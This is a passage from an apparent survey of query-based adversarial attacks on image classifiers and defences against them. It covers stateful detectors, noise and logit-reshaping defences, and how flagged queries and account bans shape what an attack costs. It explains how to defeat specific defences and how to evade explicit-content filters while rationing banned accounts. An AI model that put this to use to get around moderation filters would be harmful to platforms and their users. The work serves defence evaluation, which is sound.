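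Ali and colleagues also found that AdvQDet often raised false alarms on photographs of German traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it wrongly matched 90.7% of 720 images of 30 km/h signs with signs of other classes. For 80 km/h signs, the rate was 99.5%. A threshold of 0.95 reduced these rates to 31.8% and 72.6%, though the 30 km/h test used fewer images. When AdvQDet detects an attack, it returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could return the wrong speed limit.

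They recommend that tests of stateful detectors report false alarms, include $\ell_\infty$ attacks, vary the perturbation budget, repeat each attack from new starting points, and use an attack designed for the detector. Repairs to a detector should be tested the same way. Randomly cropping each image reduced DazzlePatch's single-run success against AdvQDet from 21% to 11%, but a version of the attack with up to 5,000 queries and other changes raised it to 17%.

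In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang proposed a two-phase detector to reduce false alarms. A detector based only on similarity flags stills from a security camera because they are nearly identical. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the classifier's scores for such stills should vary independently, while an attack's scores follow a trend because each query depends on earlier answers. The first phase groups similar queries using hashes that include a secret random number. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, to that group's scores.

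They attacked 20 images with each of five attacks, one of them a variant of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight. They mixed the first 50 queries from each run into a stream of 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The detector found nearly all the attack queries. Its average false-alarm rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. Stills made up 29% of the harmless queries and caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. This explains most of the gap between Blacklight's rates here and the 0.2% that Feng and colleagues measured on unrelated images. The detector's advantage over Blacklight would be smaller on a service that receives little video.

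Lee and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the detector's rejections. They ran two of the attacks adapted by Feng and colleagues, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, on only 20 images per dataset with a cap of 50,000 queries. Neither succeeded on any image, but with 20 images the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Both attacks respond to rejections in general and were not designed for this detector.

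Results against Blacklight in the same test suggest that the attacks were underperforming. Both attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%. On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack broke Blacklight on 55% of images, but its successful runs averaged 41,073 queries, nearly ten times the earlier figure and close to the cap. Because the attacks often failed against a detector known to be breakable, their results provide little support for the new one.

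The adaptive test also covered only the first phase. The second phase can cancel alarms, so the complete detector is more lenient than the part Lee and colleagues tested and might let through an attack that the first phase blocks.

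## 2021 to 2026: defences that disturb the returned scores

A service with a stateful detector returns accurate scores until it detects an attack. Other defences disturb the scores for every query, so an attacker can't reliably tell which changes to an image lower the margin loss. Most keep the predicted label, which is all many users need.

### Noise on the input or the output

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh, normally distributed noise of size $\nu$ to every pixel value before classifying an image, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time. Earlier that year, in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, Byun, Go and Kim had tested the same idea against eight attacks and reported that even small noise neutralised most of them with almost no loss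 of accuracy.

How much the noise hurts an attacker depends on how far apart the attacker's own test images are. NES measures a slope by moving the image a distance $\sigma$ each way along a random pattern. On a linear loss with gradient $g$, these slopes have a standard deviation of $\|g\|$ across patterns. The defender's noise adds an error with standard deviation $\alpha\|g\|/\sqrt{2}$, where $\alpha = \nu/\sigma$. The variances add, so an equally good gradient estimate takes

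$$1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}$$

times as many patterns. That is 1.5 times as many when the two noises are equal and three times as many when the defender's is twice as large.

Qin and colleagues also conclude that the ratio $\alpha$ determines the outcome. They prove an upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs to converge, and this bound grows with $(\alpha + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower bound instead. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, NES almost never failed when both noises were 0.01.

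An attacker can respond to the noise by spacing the test images further apart, but the slopes then reflect the loss near the image less closely. When Qin and colleagues raised the spacing from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can add more noise, but this lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images makes the drop smaller.

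Aithal and Li proposed Boundary Defense in 2022. It adds random noise to the logits, rather than to the input image, before the service returns them. This noise can still change the label when the top two logits are close.

### How many repeats averaging takes

The obvious reply to random noise is to send the same image many times and average the answers. Suppose each returned margin has noise with standard deviation $s$, and the attacker wants to know which of two images has the lower true margin. After $n$ queries of each, each average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true difference of $\Delta$ to equal $z$ standard errors, the attacker needs

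$$\Delta = z s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 z^2 s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $s = 0.1$, $\Delta = 0.02$ and $z = 2$, this gives $n = 2 \times 4 \times 0.01 / 0.0004 = 200$ queries of each image. Doubling the noise or halving the step quadruples this number.

Square Attack needed 73 queries on average against an undefended ResNet-50. If it had to repeat each query 200 times, a typical run would need about 14,600 queries. Most such runs would fail under a cap of 10,000 queries but succeed under a cap of 100,000, because the noise would only delay them.

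In published tests, attacks succeeded more often when they averaged more repeated queries. Qin and colleagues suggested that averaging more than ten queries does little more against their defence. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, averaged 50 and found the defence significantly vulnerable. They were promoting a rival defence, which randomly rotates or crops each image, but a separate group's results agree with theirs. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran Square Attack against input noise of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded on 56.8% of images with one query per step, 82.7% with ten and 97.0% with 25.

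With 100 repeated queries per step, the success rate fell back to 83.7%. If the stated cap of 10,000 queries applied, the attack had only 100 steps. A tester who tries only one large number of repeats at a fixed cap can therefore underestimate the attack as badly as one who doesn't repeat queries at all.

### Progress without averaging

An attacker doesn't have to be sure about each step. With the same noise and step size, a comparison based on one query of each image is right with probability $\Phi(0.02/(0.1\sqrt{2})) \approx 0.556$. Suppose half of the proposed changes lower the margin by 0.02 and half raise it by 0.02. The attacker accepts 55.6% of the good ones and 44.4% of the bad ones, so the margin falls on average by

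$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02 \times (0.556 - 0.444) \approx 0.0011$$

per proposal. Starting from a margin of 0.30, the attack reaches zero after about 270 proposals, or 530 queries. With 200 repeats of each image, nearly every decision is right, but the same progress takes about 12,600 queries.

This advantage depends on at least about 44% of proposals being helpful. Below that, the bad moves accepted by mistake outweigh the good ones, and some averaging becomes worthwhile. The attacker must also query the current image again at every comparison. Square Attack normally compares each candidate with the lowest margin seen so far, so one misleadingly low reading can block real improvements for the rest of the run.

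NES avoids that problem because it sums measurements from many directions and does not store a best score that later queries must beat. Dashtbani and colleagues ran several attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates when the attacks do not repeat queries.

| Defence | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
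| None | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 97.0% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 83.8% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Output noise | 78.4% | 87.8% | 76.5% |

NES was the least efficient of the three attacks on the undefended network, averaging 1,406 queries to Square Attack's 74, but it did best against input noise. It averaged 2,092 queries at the lower noise level and 2,998 at the higher one, so the noise at most roughly doubled the number of queries it needed. Testing with only the most efficient attack would have made input noise look considerably stronger than it was.

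Random labels also make a successful attack harder to define. In tests by Fu and colleagues, input noise of 0.02 alone made the network mislabel 4.2% of the images it had classified correctly. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may therefore have succeeded only because of the noise on that query. Ali and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that kept lowering the true class's score after the first misclassification, which gives examples that stay misclassified when the noise changes.

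### Reshaping scores without randomness

Averaging does not help an attacker if the service returns the same altered score every time. Sizhe Chen and colleagues published such a defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), in 2022. It adjusts the logits after classification so that the margin follows a chosen curve, without changing the label. It can also make the confidence scores more accurate. Dashtbani and colleagues found that AAA reduced the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.027 to 0.022.

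The first version, AAA-linear, divides the margin into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope within each:

$$D(\mathcal{L}) = 2\lfloor \mathcal{L}/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - \mathcal{L}$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 4 is reported as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change. The attacker can counter this by accepting changes that raise the reported margin.

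AAA-sine was meant to stop this by mixing rising and falling stretches. Its published formula simplifies to

$$D(\mathcal{L}) = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\tau \sin(2\pi\mathcal{L}/\tau)$$

where $\alpha$ is now a constant with a default of 0.7. At that setting, the reported margin moves the wrong way over about 43% of each interval. An attacker who always minimises gets stuck in a dip, and one who always maximises gets stuck on a peak.

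In 2026, two groups got around these defences by switching direction whenever the search stalled. Fu and colleagues switched after 23 attempts without progress. Dashtbani and colleagues called their version the Pendulum attack and built it into Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, while the average number of queries in successful runs rose from 115 to 2,946. The extra queries helped only because the attack switched direction.

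### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed their February 2026 defence to mislead an attacker in both directions. Dashed Line Defense also divides the margin into intervals of length $\tau$. If the true margin lies a distance $r$ above the bottom of its interval, the service reports one of two values, measured from the same point:

$$h\tau + (1-h)r \qquad \text{or} \qquad h\tau - hr$$

The first rises with the true margin and the second falls. The defence switches between them every time the true margin changes by a small amount. With the default $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, it switches every 0.12:

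| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 5.23 |
| 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | 4.88 |

To an attacker at 5.0, each of these improvements looks like a worse result. To escape, the attack has to reach the interval below or change the label in a single step.

Fu and colleagues prove that an attack that accepts a proposal only when it lowers the reported margin has an exponentially small chance of success, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a randomised version of the defence and assumes that each proposal changes the margin by less than a small $\epsilon$. Square Attack makes large changes, and in their experiments it still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images for one network.

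They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 2,500 queries. The table shows the remaining accuracy of WideResNet-50, one of the three networks, under the ordinary attack and three adaptations.

| Rule for accepting a change | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reported margin only | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
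| Switch direction after stalling | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Also accept half of the worse changes | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing, which accepts worse changes with a probability that falls over time, did the most damage to Dashed Line Defense. It left the defended network with 60.9% accuracy, which Fu and colleagues treat as the defence's worst case. But the same attack left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, whereas the ordinary attack left it with 1.6%. Simulated annealing was therefore a weak attack, and the 60.9% result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a capable attacker.

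Inverting the formula should give a much stronger attack, which the published tests don't include. Within each interval, the rising branch only produces values from $h\tau$ upwards, and the falling branch only produces values up to $h\tau$, so each reported margin corresponds to exactly one true margin. At the default settings, a reported margin of 0.30 is below 1.8, so it comes from the falling branch, and the true margin is $(1.8 - 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0$. A reported margin of 5.23 comes from the rising branch and decodes to $(5.23 - 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore undo the defence with no extra queries and run an ordinary attack on the decoded values. If the service returns probabilities, the difference between their logarithms gives the margin between the logits. The defender could keep $\tau$ and $h$ secret, but an attacker might be able to estimate them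 from the returned scores.

Fu and colleagues considered decoding for the randomised version, which picks a branch at random for each query. An attacker can repeat a query until two different answers appear and keep the larger. Fu and colleagues say this takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely, but it takes three, one to get the first answer and an average of two more to get the other.

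### Random Logit Scaling

The July 2026 defence by Dashtbani and colleagues multiplies all the logits by one random positive number $m$, redrawn for each query. This preserves the order of the classes but raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power $m$. Suppose the probabilities without the defence are 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for fox, a margin of 0.30 between the top two classes. With $m = 0.5$ the reported margin is 0.14, with $m = 2$ it is 0.59, and with $m = 10$ it is 0.998. They tested ranges for $m$ from 0.5 up to 10, 100 or 1,000.

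They ran six attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks and an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a cap of 10,000 queries and a main $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. On the ResNet-50, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.6% with the narrowest range and 48.5% with the widest. With the widest range, its successful runs averaged 14 queries, so most of them must have ended before the misleading scores mattered much.

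They also reported success rates at four query caps:

| Defence | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 76.1% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Random Logit Scaling, $m$ up to 10 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Random Logit Scaling, $m$ up to 1,000 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.2% |

The flat rows show a stalled search. Dashtbani and colleagues read them as genuine robustness rather than postponed attacks, but their own results suggest otherwise. Changing the scores does not remove adversarial examples, and Square Attack had found one for every image on all four undefended networks. When the attack averaged the scores from repeated queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 defended with the widest range, it succeeded on 42.5% of images with ten queries per step and 75.7% with 25. The two figures come from different sets of images, which may explain part of the increase,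 but 50 and 100 queries per step also gave more than 70%.

An attacker may not need averaging. The threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits, which are all multiplied by the same $m$. Suppose the true logits are 6, 4 and 0. With $m = 2$ the service returns 12, 8 and 0. The gap between the top two has doubled, but it is still one third of the gap between the highest and the lowest. An attacker could minimise this ratio, which doesn't depend on $m$ and reaches zero exactly where the label changes. The published tests use only averaging and the Pendulum attack, so it is unknown how well this would work. If a service returned only probabilities, a very large $m$ could round most of them to zero and hide the ratio.

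### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues (October 2026) return to a fixed answer for each image, but choose it using the network's own gradients. Let $\hat{y}$ be the true probabilities and $f$ their margin, and let $\tilde{y}$ be the returned probabilities and $\tilde{f}$ theirs. The service looks for the $\tilde{y}$ that minimises

$$\langle \nabla_x f, \nabla_x \tilde{f} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{y} - \tilde{y}\|_1 \le 0.5$$

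so that the slope an attacker measures points as far as possible from the true one. It solves this approximately, then corrects the result if the top label has changed. The extra work adds about 15% to the time per query. It also distorts the scores more than the other defences they measured. On ImageNet the average total change was 0.58, above the nominal limit, which means that 29% of the probability moved from one class to another.

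They tested four attacks with a cap of 1,000 queries. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet ViT-B/16. They did not report results at larger caps, so it is unclear whether more queries would have raised the success rate.

The measured slopes explain only part of the effect. The defence is designed to turn the reported gradient against the true one, but the relevant term in the convergence proof implies a slower attack only when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. On ten ImageNet images, the average angles ran from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. At 50 degrees, a small step along the reported gradient still makes 64% of the progress of an equal step along the true one. NES works with far less accurate estimates than that, so something else must be stopping the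 attacks, perhaps sudden jumps in the reported scores between similar images.

In the adaptive tests on ViT-B/16, averaging over ten queries succeeded on 24.0% of images and the Pendulum attack on 30.1%. Javeri and colleagues present 30.1% as the result for their worst-case attacker. Ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on the same network, so neither adaptation was suited to the defence. Gradient Confusion returns identical answers to repeated queries, so averaging them only wastes queries, and it doesn't produce the regular wave that the Pendulum attack exploits.

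### Why the three results don't give a ranking

| | Dashed Line Defense | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a repeated query | the same | different | the same |
| Query cap | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet network | WideResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Square Attack, undefended | 98.4% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Square Attack, defended | 27.7% | 48.5% to 59.6% | 33.8% |
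| Results at several caps | plotted for one network | 1,000 to 10,000 | none |

All the success rates in the table use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, but the caps differ by a factor of ten and the networks differ too, so the lowest defended figure doesn't necessarily identify the best defence. The adaptive results are even harder to compare, because each group chose its own adaptations and some of these were weaker than the ordinary attack.

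Javeri and colleagues provide the only direct comparison between two of the three defences. On the CIFAR-10 network, with 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 47.3% of images under Random Logit Scaling and 30.7% under Gradient Confusion. Bandits reversed the order, succeeding on 25.1% under Random Logit Scaling and 28.1% under Gradient Confusion. However, Javeri and colleagues used only the narrowest range for $m$, and Dashtbani and colleagues had found that the widest gave more protection.

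### Delay as a benefit, and its limit

Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker could remove their defence's randomness with enough repeated queries, but argue that the defence is still useful because the extra queries take more resources and make the attack easier to detect. The detection argument is persuasive for attacks that average the scores from repeated queries, because 200 copies of one image are the easiest pattern for a stateful detector to catch.

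The delay is limited, however, because an attacker can ignore the scores. All three defences of 2026 keep the predicted label, so a label-only attack gets the same answers with or without them. Dashtbani and colleagues consider this a minor gap, arguing that such attacks need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. That comparison is out of date for untargeted attacks on ordinary networks. On an undefended ResNet-50, the label-only attacks ADBA and DPAttack averaged 249 and 180 queries, compared with 73 for the score-based Square Attack. The tests may have used different images and network weights, but on such a network, disturbing the scores seems to add a few hundred queries at most.

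The delay could matter more against targeted attacks, where the label-only methods tested so far still need tens of thousands of queries on ImageNet. Input noise is a partial exception to the ceiling because it can change the label near the decision boundary, which also disturbs label-only attacks.

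## 2022 to 2026: what an attack costs beyond its query count

A few hundred extra queries can cost an attacker less than a dollar or lead to the loss of a dozen accounts, depending on how the service reacts. Most papers count every query equally, which makes sense if the service charges a fixed fee per query and does nothing else. But a service with a content filter may close an account that repeatedly uploads images the filter blocks, while ignoring harmless uploads such as holiday photographs.

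### Counting flagged queries

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier assigns it to a class the service wants to keep out, such as explicit images. The definition depends on the classifier's answer, whatever the image really shows. A harmless photograph that the filter wrongly blocks is a flagged query, and a successful adversarial example is an ordinary one. They give the cost of an attack as

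$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

The table compares five label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with each image's original class treated as the forbidden one. It gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the median perturbation to 10 in $\ell_2$ norm or $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ norm.

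| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| $\ell_2$ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| $\ell_2$ | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| $\ell_2$ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Counting only flagged queries does not change how the attacks rank within each norm, but it narrows some gaps. Opt used 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones. The flagged share is high because these attacks search around the decision boundary, where about half of the trial images fall on the original's side. Score-based attacks usually have an even larger share flagged. If an attack starts from the original image and stops at its first success, the filter flags every query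 except the last.

### Trading flagged queries for ordinary ones

Much of the flagging comes from binary search. It takes about ten queries to locate the boundary to within one of 1,000 positions between an image that passes the filter and the original, and the filter flags about five of those queries. Debenedetti and colleagues replace it with a line search, which starts at the passing image and moves towards the original one position at a time until the filter flags a query. This takes one flagged query but about 500 ordinary ones on average. As a compromise, a two-stage search first moves in steps of about 32 positions, then searches the last step one position at a time, which takes about two flagged queries and 31 ordinary ones.

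They built "stealthy" versions of several attacks around the line search. The next table combines their medians with the changes they report for these versions, and adds the total cost if a flagged query costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Ordinary queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS ($\ell_\infty$) | 244 | 84 | 24,500 |
| Stealthy RayS ($\ell_\infty$) | 103 | 290 | 10,600 |
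| Opt ($\ell_2$) | 4,975 | 4,756 | 502,000 |
| Stealthy Opt ($\ell_2$) | 686 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump ($\ell_2$) | 953 | 799 | 96,000 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump ($\ell_2$) | 611 | 1.1 million | 1.2 million |

Here the ranking does change. Opt was the least efficient of the original $\ell_2$ attacks, yet its stealthy version triggers fewer flags than the original HopSkipJump. However, it makes so many ordinary queries that its total cost is the highest in the table. Stealthy HopSkipJump has a lower total cost than the original only when a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. RayS is much easier to improve, because most of its queries measure distances. A version with a two-stage search that also stops early once a direction is clearly better made 1.77 times fewer flagged queries than the original RayS and 8% fewer ordinary ones.

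Debenedetti and colleagues also prove that Opt's gradient estimate, combined with line search, needs fewer flagged queries than the one used by Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, by a factor that grows with $d^2$. The proof has little bearing on attacks of practical length because it sets the number of random directions per step to $T/d$, where $T$ is the number of steps. An attack on an ImageNet image would need about 150,000 steps to reach one direction per step. In the ImageNet experiments, the stealthy attacks used 1.4 to 1.6 times fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump.

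### When the attack with fewer queries costs more

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of explicit images. To reach a median perturbation of $32/255$, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The stealthy version needed 311, of which it flagged 79. With ordinary queries at 1 unit and flagged ones at 100, the costs are

$$\text{RayS: } 53 \times 1 + 172 \times 100 = 17{,}253$$
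$$\text{Stealthy RayS: } 232 \times 1 + 79 \times 100 = 8{,}132$$

RayS sends 28% fewer queries than the stealthy version but costs more than twice as much. At a tenth of a cent per ordinary query, attacking an image would cost $17.25 with RayS and $8.13 with the stealthy version. The stealthy version would be cheaper even if a flagged query cost only twice as much as an ordinary one.

The prices in this example are hypothetical, because the detector's owner charged the same for every query. The test used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled explicit, and the perturbations were large enough to notice.

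Flags can also be converted into the number of accounts an attacker needs. In 2023, Meta's published rules restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If each flag counts as a violation and the attacker abandons each account at the seventh, RayS uses about 25 accounts per image and the stealthy version about 12. An attacker who waits out the one-day restriction could use each account for ten violations, which reduces the numbers to 18 and 8.

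Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from such rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The upper figure looks too high for X, which allowed 2,400 posts a day. They guess that X suspended accounts after five to ten violations, so an account posting at the limit for one day would make 240 to 480 posts per violation. The same account would have to post for three to six weeks to reach 10,000 posts per violation, but they assume that an attack should last no more than a few days.

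### Minimising the total cost

The stealthy attacks treat ordinary queries as free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, instead minimise

$$\text{total cost} = N_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c^\star + N_{\text{ordinary}} \cdot 1$$

where $c^\star$ is the full price of a flagged query in units of an ordinary one. In the earlier notation, $c^\star = 1 + c_{\text{flagged}}/c_0$.

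They use X's limits to show why ordinary queries matter. They estimate that stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flags would use up ten accounts, but a million posts would take more than 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. The medians in the table above give a lower ratio, about 1.1 million ordinary queries to 611 flagged ones, but the ordinary posts would still use up about 470 accounts, compared with about 61 for the flags.

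Their method changes two parts of a label-only attack. The first is the search for the boundary. Instead of halving the remaining range, their asymmetric search divides it in the ratio $1:c^\star$, so each query stays close to the side that passes. For 1,000 equally likely positions and $c^\star = 100$, the expected costs work out as follows:

| Search | Flagged queries | Ordinary queries | Expected cost |
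|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 5 | 5 | 504 |
| Line | 1 | 500 | 599 |
| Asymmetric, 1:100 | 1.7 | 87 | 258 |
| Two-stage line | 1.9 | 31 | 224 |

Asymmetric search has about half the cost of binary search. The two-stage search has a slightly lower cost still in this case, although Salmani and colleagues say that their asymmetric split minimises the expected cost. At $c^\star = 1{,}000$ the order changes again. Asymmetric search moves one position at a time, as the line search does, and its cost is about 1,500, compared with about 2,000 for the two-stage search and 5,000 for binary search.

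The second change is to gradient estimation, which uses most of HopSkipJump's queries. The asymmetric version centres its samples slightly inside the passing region instead of on the boundary, where about half of the trial images get flagged. It also gives the rarer flagged answers more weight. If 90% of the trial images pass, each passing answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged one 0.9. At $c^\star = 100$, the budget for 100 evenly split trials covers about 460 trials with this 90/10 split. Each answer gives less information on average, but near a flat boundary the larger sample more than compensates, and the estimate's cosine with the true normal is about 1.6 times as high.

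Salmani and colleagues made these changes to HopSkipJump, GeoDA and CGBA. They also added the new search to SurFree, which does not estimate gradients. They used 500 ImageNet images and counted each flagged query as 2, 5, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or infinitely many unflagged ones. The table gives HopSkipJump's median $\ell_2$ distance on one network for the four lowest of these values. The third column estimates how many queries each budget allows when half are flagged.

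| Price of a flagged query | Total cost allowed | Queries this buys | Original | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The changes make little difference when a flagged query costs twice as much as an ordinary one, but they roughly halve the perturbation when it costs 100 or 1,000 times as much. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40%, which in their main results are reductions in perturbation size at the same total cost. The new gradient estimate alone achieves roughly this reduction, and combining the two changes reduced the perturbation further for HopSkipJump.

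They compared their four attacks with stealthy HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 at the three highest weights for flagged queries, and all four found smaller perturbations. Asymmetric HopSkipJump gives the fairest comparison because it modifies the same attack, whereas unmodified CGBA was already better than unmodified HopSkipJump. Asymmetric HopSkipJump still found smaller perturbations at an infinite weight, where only flagged queries count, even though the stealthy attacks were designed for that setting.

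### Surrogates, data and tuning

An attacker with a surrogate model can do offline some of the work that would otherwise take queries. When Suya and colleagues started Square Attack with a transfer attack from four surrogates, its average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, and it still succeeded on every image. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, that saves about $5.28 per image. An attacker who spent $1,000 training the surrogates would need to attack about 190 images to recover the money, but for common tasks, suitable networks are free to download.

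Private tasks are harder, because the attacker may have neither a ready-made network nor similar data. The attacker can copy the target by training on its answers, but getting those answers also takes queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, or about $9,600 at Clarifai's old price. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that copying a content filter also requires examples that the filter flags. A pure transfer attack from an existing network doesn't require copying the target, and it risks a flag only when the attacker submits the finished image.

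Query counts often leave out the queries spent on tuning because tuning happens before the measured attack begins. Feng and colleagues include the queries that their attacks use to adapt to a stateful detector. The omission matters most for an attacker with few targets. If tuning took 1,000 queries, it would add ten queries per image for an attack on 100 images, but all 1,000 for an attack on one. Preparation can also use up accounts. Feng and colleagues need a second account to test whether a detector shares its store between users.

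### Whether to count local computation

Papers on transfer attacks usually compare methods after the same number of steps on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care about time, and that the time per step can vary widely. They ran targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using four surrogates against a DenseNet201. After 100 steps each, the MIDI-FGSM attack had a slightly lower success rate than the SMI-FGSM attack. When both had 30 minutes per batch of five images, MIDI-FGSM had the higher success rate because its steps were nearly twice as fast. With enough time, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

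Running an attack for longer doesn't always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten steps, although its loss on the surrogates kept improving. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so neither loss nor success on the surrogates showed when to stop. To find the best stopping point, an attacker would have to query the target.

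Running time can also change the ranking of query-based attacks. BayesOpt, a label-only attack, fits a statistical model to its past queries to choose the next one. On Inception-v3 it succeeded more often than RayS at small query counts, but RayS was far ahead after the same running time. BayesOpt's model needs a matrix with a row and a column for every past query, so after 1,000 queries the matrix has a million entries. When the attacks had access to scores, Square Attack beat BayesOpt by both query count and running time.

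Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, take the opposite view and treat all local computation as free. They study distillation, in which someone trains a language model on the answers of another company's model. In their threat model, only queries and distinct prompts count towards the budget, because the provider controls access to its service but not the attacker's machines. They applied this threat model to a defence that alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training. The defence's original evaluation had left out a simple step, deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers, which took no extra queries and significantly raised the accuracy of the model trained on them.

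When making a claim about a defence, it is safer to assume the attacker has unlimited computing time, since the defender can't rely on the attacker having a slow computer. That assumption is less useful for choosing between attacks, because a method that takes a week per image may be too slow to use. Running time also depends on the hardware and the code. Suya and colleagues measured theirs on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, and a different attack could do better on a newer one. For query-based attacks, they recommend reporting running time alongside the number of queries. This is the most practical of the three approaches, because a defender can ignore the running time and an attacker with a deadline can take it into account.

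### From costs to a query cap

A query cap can follow from what the attacker is able to spend. Suppose the attacker has $M$ dollars for queries that cost $p$ each, and $A$ accounts that each allow $r$ queries a day for $T$ days. If the service closes an account after $k$ flags and flags a share $\phi$ of the attack's queries, the cap is roughly

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{M}{p},\; A\,r\,T,\; \frac{A\,k}{\phi}\right)$$

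In an invented example, an attacker has $20, two days and three accounts. Queries cost $2.40 per thousand, and each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day and seven flags in total. The money covers about 8,300 queries, the rate limit allows 6,000, and the accounts allow 21 flags. At the flagged shares measured on the commercial detector, the flag limit stops RayS after about 27 queries and the stealthy version after about 82, well short of their medians of 225 and 311. Capping both attacks at 6,000 queries would ignore the flag limit, which matters most here.

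An attacker who can buy more accounts pays for each flag instead of facing a fixed limit on flags. If an account costs $1 and survives seven flags, each flag costs about 14 cents. A flagged query then costs about 60 times as much as an ordinary one, and this ratio can serve as $c^\star$.

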